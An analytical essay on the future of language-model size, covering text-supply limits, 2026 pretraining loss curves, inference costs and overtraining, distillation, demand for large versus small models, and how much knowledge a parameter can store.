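In a 2024 study, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By that estimate, training a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would use most of the stock, and training one with 100 trillion parameters would require several times more text than exists.

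Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes soon became much less useful. Four passes over 50 trillion tokens would be enough to train the 10-trillion-parameter model. Patel and Han say heavy filtering makes the shortage worse, since a developer who keeps only the best pages has to repeat them dozens of times. They leave open whether model-generated text can fill the gap, and note that if it can't, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall.

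The limit is much looser for sparse models. A model with 10 trillion total parameters and K3's active share of 3.7% would use 370 billion parameters for each token. At 20 tokens per active parameter, it would need 7.4 trillion training tokens and slightly less compute than GPT-4. The rule of 20 comes from dense models, and the Apple experiments suggest that sparse models should get more text per active parameter, but even five times as much would be only 37 trillion tokens. Overtraining would use more of the text supply. At 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need 200 trillion tokens.

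A shortage of text is a good reason to doubt that dense models will reach 100 trillion parameters, but it gives little reason to expect total parameter counts to stop growing at 2026 sizes.

### The loss curves of 2026

If pretraining were nearing its limits, the loss of the newest models should be levelling off. Until late 2026, outsiders could not check this for the leading developers. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of their training.

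Two days later, the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the numbers. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by 17%. The factor of seven depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

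Steady growth in compute can't produce such a bend. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, if a developer started from GPT-4's budget and multiplied compute by 4.5 each year, the loss would fall by 0.020 in the first year, 0.015 in the second and 0.012 in the third. (OpenAI's test text is different, so only the slowing pattern carries over.) The loss can fall faster only if compute growth accelerates, the training method improves, or the developer is catching up.

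The bend could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if the curve was not corrected for the change, it would hide some of the progress made in 2024. That would exaggerate the flat part of the curve but would not create the drop two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

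Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, from early 2023. GPT-4.5, released between them, had a lower loss, which Mowshowitz attributes to its larger size. GPT-5.5 later scored about the same as GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's models shrank after GPT-4, as their prices suggest, better methods may have roughly made up for the lost parameters.

The most specific explanation for the drop comes from *gw's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026). gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026, at the time of the bend. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud as two years of research producing results at once. In gw's account, the fix let OpenAI quickly use the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw presents this as the leading explanation,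 not as established fact.

On this account, the drop is a catch-up, like the growth in parameters around 2018, and should slow once the backlog is gone. Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 experiments and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, but it is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their curves can't be compared directly.

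Either way, the curves are evidence against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit by 2026. Raschka draws that conclusion from OpenAI's chart, but would still like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of better methods. Readers still couldn't infer the parameter count from such a chart, because a developer can lower the loss by adding parameters, adding or improving text, or improving the training method.

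Patel and Han combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with the same small compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ operations. By 2025, better text had cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They think the benefit of cleaner text may be smaller for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that the main value of new designs was to make larger training runs possible.

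The startup Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a much larger saving. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of that model's compute and roughly half of GPT-3's. Two models with the same loss can therefore have training budgets that differ by more than a factor of ten, so a parameter count estimated from the loss would be badly wrong.

Loss is also hardly affected by reinforcement learning, the part of training that changed most after 2023, which rewards a finished text predictor for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss dropped but two such indices showed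 no corresponding bend. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which would let capability and loss change separately.

The scaling laws cover only pretraining, so if a developer moves half of a training budget to reinforcement learning, the best model size falls by about 30%.

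## The argument that larger models will not be needed

Scaling laws give the best model size for a training budget, but they don't show whether customers will pay to run a model of that size. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that model size might stop growing because of the cost of running larger models. In their view, limited capability no longer held back adoption. Companies could already have built many products with existing models and hadn't, partly because of cost. Cost matters most for agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and can call a model tens or hundreds of times. A developer might therefore decide against a larger model even if it would have new abilities.

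Prices in mid-2024 supported this argument. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the most expensive model, presumably also the largest, was no longer the most capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost a fifth as much as the older Claude 3 Opus and performed better.

Narayanan and Kapoor compared language models to computer processors and airliners. In the 2000s, chip makers stopped raising clock speeds because further increases cost too much and brought little benefit. In the 1970s, airliners stopped getting faster because the market preferred to save fuel. In both cases, growth ended suddenly and the end could not have been predicted from the earlier trends. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might grow by another couple of orders of magnitude, or not at all. Their argument doesn't depend on a technical limit, so evidence that loss is still falling doesn't refute it.

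The comparisons are less helpful for judging how long a halt would last. An airliner's fuel use at a given speed depends largely on air resistance, which doesn't change, but a model of a given size gets cheaper to run whenever chips improve. After clock speeds stalled, chip makers put more processor cores on each chip, so total computing power kept growing. Mixtures of experts similarly let a model's total parameters grow while the computation per token hardly changes. The argument from cost therefore applies mostly to active parameters.

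### Training a smaller model for longer

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, begins his explanation of why models shrank after GPT-4 with the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. Until then, developers had chosen model sizes that kept training cheap for a given level of capability. Once they were spending heavily on running their models, they could save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than would minimize training costs under the scaling laws.

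Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. For a dense model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $T$ tokens served to users over its lifetime, the total compute is

$$C_{\text{life}} = 6ND + 2NT.$$

The developer fixes the loss it wants and looks for the cheapest combination of $N$ and $D$ that reaches it.

A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger model's loss and use less compute overall once it has served enough tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected constants for estimating this tradeoff. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, halving the parameters to 35 billion raises the part of the loss that comes from model size by 0.022. To offset this, the part that comes from limited text must fall from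 0.075 to 0.053, which requires 2.6 times as much text, or 3.65 trillion tokens. Training then takes 7.7 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.9 × 10²³, an increase of 30%. The smaller model uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it serves, so it makes up for the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about eight months at 10 billion tokens a day.

The next table extends the calculation to other model sizes with the same loss. The last column gives the number of served tokens at which each size is the cheapest.

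| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to 70 billion | Served tokens needed to pay off | Served tokens at which it is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0 | – | 0.1 trillion |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 2.0 | 6.5 trillion | 41 trillion |
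| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 24 trillion | 360 trillion |

Halving the model's size is the best choice at 9 trillion served tokens, but halving it again requires nearly 40 times as much demand. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters cannot reach the target loss even with unlimited training text, because the loss due to its size alone exceeds the target.

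The savings may also be smaller than the table suggests. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, one of them on 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than one would predict from models trained on ordinary amounts of text. The Chinchilla constants come from such models. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table needs about 100 tokens per parameter, which is near the upper end of that ordinary range. The smallest model needs about 1,700, so it probably takes more compute than the table suggests.

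The same calculation shows when overtraining can stop growth. At the cheapest size,

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \left(1 + \frac{T}{3D}\right)\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

With no users ($T = 0$), this is the condition for the best model size when only training is counted. The best size falls as the number of served tokens per training token rises. But if served and training tokens grow at the same rate, the factor in brackets stays constant, and the best size rises with compute just as it would without users. Overtraining slows the growth of the best size only while served tokens grow faster than training tokens.

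### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic text

Erdil's next reason is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the large model generates text and the small one trains on it. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model on the probabilities the large one assigns to every possible next token. Each example then carries more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic likely used distillation to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

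Early evidence on how well distillation works was mixed. *Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023) describes Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT output. The Stanford researchers found that Alpaca performed comparably to ChatGPT, but others then found that it had learned ChatGPT's style more than its content. Later methods narrowed the gap with ChatGPT. Lohn expected distillation to work best for narrow tasks, because a model that answers questions on any subject may need many parameters to store the facts.

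Test-time compute is another substitute for size. For the same money, a model a tenth of the size can write about ten times as many tokens of reasoning before it answers. Long reasoning also makes speed more important. Developers used to consider a model fast enough if it wrote about as fast as people read. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one it shows has to run about ten times as fast to seem equally quick, which is easier for a smaller model.

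Synthetic text, which models generate for training other models, lets a developer use more computation for training without adding parameters. Suppose a teacher model has three times as many parameters as its student and generates ten tokens for every one the developer keeps. Generating the ten tokens takes 60 operations per student parameter, and training on the one that is kept takes 6. Each synthetic training token therefore requires 11 times as much computation as one from the web. If the developer keeps Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters and uses the same total computation, the student has to be 3.3 times smaller (the square root of 11).

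Erdil also cites the move from the 2020 scaling laws to Chinchilla's, which called for smaller models at the same training budget. This change would have favored smaller models even if no customers used them, so not all of the shrinkage after GPT-4 is evidence for the argument from cost.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4.5

OpenAI tested demand for a very large model by releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. These prices were 15 to 30 times those of its existing model (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model yet and as "very large and compute-intensive", and OpenAI was already unsure whether it would keep offering the model to developers.

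Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* says the reason was that GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and delay. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July, after four and a half months.

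The GPT-4.1 announcement includes scores for both models and for o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% | 77.2% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% | 49.3% |
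| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 37.3% | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 54.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.5 still had the best score on half of these tests, but its lead over GPT-4.1 was small and its output cost almost 19 times as much. The small reasoning model o3-mini beat it easily at mathematics. GPT-4.5 had a much larger advantage in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, while o3-mini answered 15% correctly.

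Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes OpenAI's former research chief, Bob McGrew, as saying that the reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He concluded that pretraining was not the best use of compute at the time. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expected the largest gains to come from reasoning on top of an extremely powerful base model.

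Some developers wanted to keep GPT-4.5. In an OpenAI developer forum thread about the model's removal, one user found GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o but far behind GPT-4.5, and wrote "I guess size matters". Another was already hesitant to use GPT-4.5 because of its price.

The withdrawal is good evidence that in 2025 few API customers would pay that much for the extra quality. It is weaker evidence that size had stopped being useful, because OpenAI never sold a version of GPT-4.5 with reasoning and had written that larger models would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. The hardware of the time also put large models at a disadvantage. A server has to hold the whole model in memory however few people use it, so a large model costs far more per token when it has few users. Nvidia's 72-chip systems, which make very large models easier to run, were only beginning to arrive.

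### Downloads and agents

Judging by download counts, users seem to strongly prefer small models. In July 2023, the two most popular language models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, had 110 million and 561 million parameters, and users downloaded each more than 40 million times a month. Lohn also found that users downloaded the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 25 times as often as the 65-billion-parameter version.

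These numbers are weak evidence of demand for the best models. Lohn notes that the most capable models were proprietary and so weren't on the site. The two most popular ones, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, help programs classify and search text rather than hold conversations. Downloads also don't measure use, since a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. The LLaMA comparison is fairer, but the small version ran on a single GPU and the large one usually needed several, so many users may have been unable to run the large one.

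*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, makes a more direct case for small models. It argues that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a request to another program in a fixed format. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters can learn such a step from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which the agent produces during its normal work. The researchers estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They would still call a large model occasionally, for general reasoning and open conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey published a few months later, recommends the same division of labour.

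The saving of 10 to 30 times is roughly the ratio of the models' sizes, so it applies to dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, not much more than the Nvidia researchers' limit for a small model. It needs far more memory than a 10-billion-parameter model, but a company with enough users can spread that cost over many requests. The Nvidia researchers accept a related objection, that providers find it easier to keep one general model busy than many specialised ones, and they consider the question open. They also acknowledge that new agents kept using large general models, and they blame existing investments, unsuitable benchmarks and a lack of publicity for small models. Another possible reason is that a long task can fail at any step, so developers may prefer to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

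### Prices and demand in 2026

By late 2026, customers could buy the most capable models for less than OpenAI had charged for GPT-4.

| Date | Model | Price per million output tokens | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $60 | general |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $150 | general, but withdrawn from the API in July |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | $125 | selected organisations |
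| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $50 | general |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $50 | general |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | general |

None of these developers has published a parameter count, so the table doesn't prove that larger models became affordable. But if Li's estimates of a few trillion parameters for recent flagships are roughly right, the price of running a parameter has fallen a lot since 2023.

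Demand for the most expensive models was strong enough to strain supply. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers had to pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity. The forecast was partly advertising, but Anthropic would have had little reason to restrict the model if demand were low.

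Customers also pay more for harder work. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the next model down, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic advised customers to give Fable 5 their "most challenging work", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. But Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that the company recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for daily tasks, and that professionals switch quickly to cheaper models if performance holds up. The Nvidia researchers proposed a similar division of labour, but with much smaller models at both levels.

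Cheaper models also catch up quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results on 14 benchmarks. The cheaper Opus 5.5 beat the previous top-tier models, Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version Mythos 5.1, on 13 of them, with a split result on the other. But the new top tier then beat Opus 5.5 on the same 13. The gap was small on some coding tests and very large on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects and where Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%.

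A customer whose task stays the same can therefore wait and switch to a cheaper model, while one who keeps finding harder tasks has a reason to keep buying the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability no longer limited adoption fits the first customer much better than the second. Even the best model failed more often than it succeeded on the freelance projects, so capability was still a limit there.

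### Causes that run out

Several of the forces that shrank models can't keep shrinking them. The correction of the 2020 scaling laws was a one-time change. A developer also can't shift more than its whole budget from pretraining to reasoning or synthetic text. Moving 90% of a training budget elsewhere cuts the optimal model size by a factor of about three, and growth in the remaining 10% then raises it again.

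Overtraining can offset growth for longer, but not indefinitely. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer keeping its model the same size must raise tokens per parameter 4.5-fold every year. Going from Chinchilla's 20 to 2,000, the upper end of what Patel and Han report, takes about three years. Another three years would bring it to about 200,000. A model with 100 billion active parameters would then need 20,000 trillion training tokens, but the stock of public text is around 300 trillion tokens.

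Erdil expected the shrinkage to end for a similar reason. He thought spending on inference would probably not keep growing as fast as it did in the rush after GPT-4. If he is right, the ratio of served tokens to training tokens will rise more slowly, and so will the pressure to overtrain.

### Cheaper chips and harder problems

Better hardware lets customers afford larger models. Lohn calculated that, under the Chinchilla rule, a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about ten times as much to run. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the computation for each token grows 2.1-fold. The cost of an operation would then have to roughly halve each year to keep the price per token constant.

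Suppose instead that the cost of computation halves every two years and that customers won't pay more per token. Active parameters can then grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, which is about half the rate the scaling law implies. The price limit would slow the growth of models in use but not stop it. Sparser designs could let total parameters grow faster.

Erdil also expects larger models to gain more from a large reasoning budget. A small model may fail to follow a long argument or miss the complex patterns that a hard problem requires, so extra tokens help it less. To see how much the problem's difficulty can matter, suppose that a small model costs a tenth as much per attempt as a large one, that attempts are independent, and that a program can recognise a correct answer.

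| | Small model, one attempt | Small model, ten attempts | Large model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 50% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Hard problem | 1% | 10% | 20% |

The options in the last two columns cost the same. The small model is the better choice for the easy problem, and the large model is better for the hard one. In practice, repeated attempts are less useful than in the table, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and many tasks have no automatic way to check an answer.

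The strength of this reply depends on which future tasks provide most of the value. Test-time compute is a good substitute for size on tasks that small models can already do half the time, but a poor one on tasks that they almost never complete. Comparing o3-mini with GPT-4.5 doesn't settle the question, because only o3-mini was trained to reason.

### A model with 100 trillion parameters

Erdil also calculated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up about 50 times, to around 100 trillion parameters, could run on 2024 hardware at 10 to 20 tokens per second, at a price of about $3,000 per million output tokens. That is 20 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5 and 75 times the price of Fable 5.2.

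At that speed the model would write 36,000 to 72,000 tokens an hour, for $108 to $216. A skilled professional costs about as much, and a model that reasons at length before answering could easily cost more than a person for the same work. Erdil therefore guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and long reasoning would serve most customers better than a 100-trillion-parameter model, although he called this speculative.

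The estimate is probably too high for a model built in 2026 or later, because it assumes 2024 chips and scales up every part of GPT-4, including the active parameters. A model with 100 trillion total parameters and Kimi K3's active share would use 3.7 trillion parameters for each token, 36 times as many as K3. That would still be very expensive, but on chips that cost a tenth as much to run, each token would cost less than four times what a K3 token costs on current hardware. Erdil's figure shows that a model of this size was uneconomic for most purposes in 2024, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on size.

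### The largest model and the most used model

Even if customers stop buying larger models, developers may keep training them to use as teachers for smaller models. A teacher doesn't have to be fast or cheap enough to sell. A model with 1 trillion active parameters could generate 1 trillion tokens of training text with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Meta used its unreleased Behemoth model as a teacher.

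Distillation can also weaken the case for building a teacher model. Lohn points out that if a few hundred dollars' worth of output is enough to train a good imitation, competitors can copy a large model and sell the copy for less, while the original developer still has to pay for the expensive training run. To guard against this, Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 and has the less capable Opus 4.8 answer any that look like part of an attempt to distil the model.

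Large models can also pay for themselves with a small share of the traffic. If a provider serves 95% of its tokens with a small model and 5% with one priced ten times higher per token, the large model brings in about a third of the revenue. Someone who looked only at token counts might conclude that people had settled on small models, even though the large one was still an important part of the business.

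The size of the most used model could therefore level off years before the size of the largest model trained. The evidence for the first plateau is fairly good, at least for active parameters, because most requests are easy, cheaper models keep improving, and customers watch prices. The cost argument is much weaker for the largest model trained, because developers can recover the expense by using it for harder tasks and to train better small models. How small the most used model can stay depends on how much of the larger model's ability it can hold.

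## How much capacity the tasks require

A model's parameters store what it has learned, so a model could in principle become large enough to store everything useful for its tasks. To judge how close models are to that size, we need to know how much information a parameter can hold and how much the tasks require. Instead of estimating these quantities, some people have proposed the number of connections in the human brain as a target size.

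### Bits per parameter

The natural unit of capacity is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts to measure how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. Their program invented up to 20 million people, picked a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer for each one at random, and described each person in English sentences with varied wording. Because the details were random, no model could guess them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information they contained, which was 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name. For a million people, the total is about 55 million bits.

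The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on these biographies. They used the probabilities a model gave the names and details to calculate how many bits it had learned. The best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with slightly more capacity than the facts required learned nearly all of them, so storing the facts about a million people takes about 30 million parameters. After further training on questions and answers, the models could answer questions about these facts, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

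A model stored 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times, in the same or different wordings. After 100 exposures per fact, it stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Encoding a string takes all 704 bits if the model has learned nothing about it and almost none if the model has memorized it, so the number of bits saved measures how much the model memorized. As the researchers trained a model on more strings, the total saving rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

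The two experiments count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn some English and connect each fact to a name, and the count of 2 bits leaves out the capacity this used. Morris and colleagues' models only had to reproduce strings, and the measurement included every bit they stored. They also trained for a million steps, so they saw each string in the smaller datasets many thousands of times. These differences probably explain most of the gap, although neither paper tests them separately. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. Two bits is the better guide for facts that a model has to be able to use, though there is no universal constant.

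### What a trillion parameters could hold

English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word of the combined text. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a low figure is plausible because most words in an article repeat familiar facts or serve only a grammatical function. The table compares the estimate with the capacity of a trillion parameters.

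| Conditions | Bits per parameter | A trillion parameters hold | Multiple of 14 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion bits (450 gigabytes) | 257 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 trillion bits (250 gigabytes) | 143 |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1 trillion bits (125 gigabytes) | 71 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, parameters cut to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 700 billion bits (88 gigabytes) | 50 |
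| Facts seen 100 times, among junk | about 0.05 | 50 billion bits (6 gigabytes) | 3.6 |

For the last row, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about. The model then stored about 20 times less useful knowledge. Much longer training recovered most of the loss. Adding a special marker at the start of each useful text cut the loss to a factor of two.

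At these rates, the 14 billion bits would fit into 7 billion parameters with ideal training, or 280 billion if the training data includes the junk. These estimates extrapolate from models with at most half a billion parameters, but even the higher one is a tenth of Kimi K3's total parameter count.

Storing Wikipedia word for word would take more room, 45 billion bits at a generous 10 bits per word. A trillion parameters could hold about 80 copies if they stored text at the same rate as random strings.

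Memorizing larger collections would take more parameters, though. Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Memorizing all public text would take far more. The unavoidable loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula is 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token, so 300 trillion tokens contain nearly 800 trillion bits that no model could predict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them would take about 220 trillion parameters, or somewhat fewer because much of the text repeats itself. Models far larger than a trillion parameters would therefore still have more to memorize, and how much of that capacity is useful depends on whether the extra information is worth storing.

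For a mixture of experts, the parameter count relevant to capacity is close to the total. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. These models stored 1.3 times less information per parameter, counting all experts, than dense models. Kimi K3 is sparser than any model they tested, so it may store even less per parameter.

Real models can't come close to memorizing their training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, the models memorized less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share.

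### Skills that compress and facts that don't

Learning a rule can take much less storage than memorizing every answer. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a table of the answers takes about 16 million bits. The method of long multiplication takes far fewer bits to store and also works for longer numbers. No such rule gives a college's founding year, so a model has to store it. This takes about 9 bits even if the model can guess that the year lies between 1500 and 2025.

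If developers keep finding better ways to teach general methods, the size needed for a given skill should fall. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They trained a family of small reference models and estimated how large a member of that family would have to be to match another model's benchmark scores. Dividing this effective size by the other model's actual size gives its capability density:

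$$\rho = \frac{\text{effective parameters}}{\text{actual parameters}}$$

A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models tested on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, so the number of parameters needed for a given score halved in that time. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model about four months later. A later version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

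These rates imply an eleven- or twelvefold improvement each year, but better methods probably account for only part of it. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and cleaner training text. Meta's first Llama models trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so part of the rise in density comes from overtraining. Some models had also trained on material similar to the tests. Benjamin and Lawrence consider the law suspect, partly because the largest reference model that Xiao's team trained to relate size to loss had only 0.8 billion parameters.

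Li looked for the same improvement in the recall of obscure facts and didn't find it. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have predicted 1.29 points a month. Li also checked how scores on standard tests changed at a fixed size:

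| Test | Mainly measures | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder questions on many subjects | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | questions on many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster models of a given size improved on it. At the rate measured on GPQA, models of the same size would gain about 24 points in a year. Scores on SimpleQA, the purely factual test, hardly changed, though the sample is only ten models.

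Li says the result falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts. But they found the result very robust. It held when they allowed for differences between developers and model families, and when they changed the scoring.

Both findings can hold because skills compress, with one method covering many cases, while every rare fact needs its own storage. However, the evidence doesn't show that recall is completely fixed. At the upper end of Li's 95% interval, 0.33 points a month, the parameters needed for a given level of recall would fall 1.8-fold a year, still far slower than elevenfold.

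Storage also limits how far the densing law can go. If density kept doubling every 3.5 months for three more years, a model with 800 million parameters could match the scores of one with a trillion. The smaller model might reason as well as the larger one, but it couldn't store as much knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold only 1.6 billion bits, about a ninth of the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks.

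### Storing facts or looking them up

For a fixed set of skills, compression means that models should shrink. For a moving target, write $N$ for actual size and $N_{\text{eff}}$ for the effective size that the tasks demand. Since $N = N_{\text{eff}}/\rho$,

$$\text{growth of } N = \text{growth of } N_{\text{eff}} - \text{growth of } \rho,$$

with all three in orders of magnitude per year. The densing law puts the last term at 1.0 to 1.1. Successive flagships from the same open-weight developers grew by 0.2 to 0.4 a year, so if the law applied to them, their effective size grew by 1.2 to 1.5. Developers spent the savings on harder tasks and then added parameters as well. Compression by itself therefore doesn't produce a plateau. Size levels off only if the difficulty of the tasks people pay for rises no faster than density.

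By contrast, better training barely reduces the space needed for rare facts, so a model has to grow to know more of them. The best models answered only about a quarter of Li's hardest questions, so there is no sign that they are running out of rare facts to learn. But the returns diminish. On Li's line, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 900 billion more to gain 16 points, and another 9 trillion to gain the next 16.

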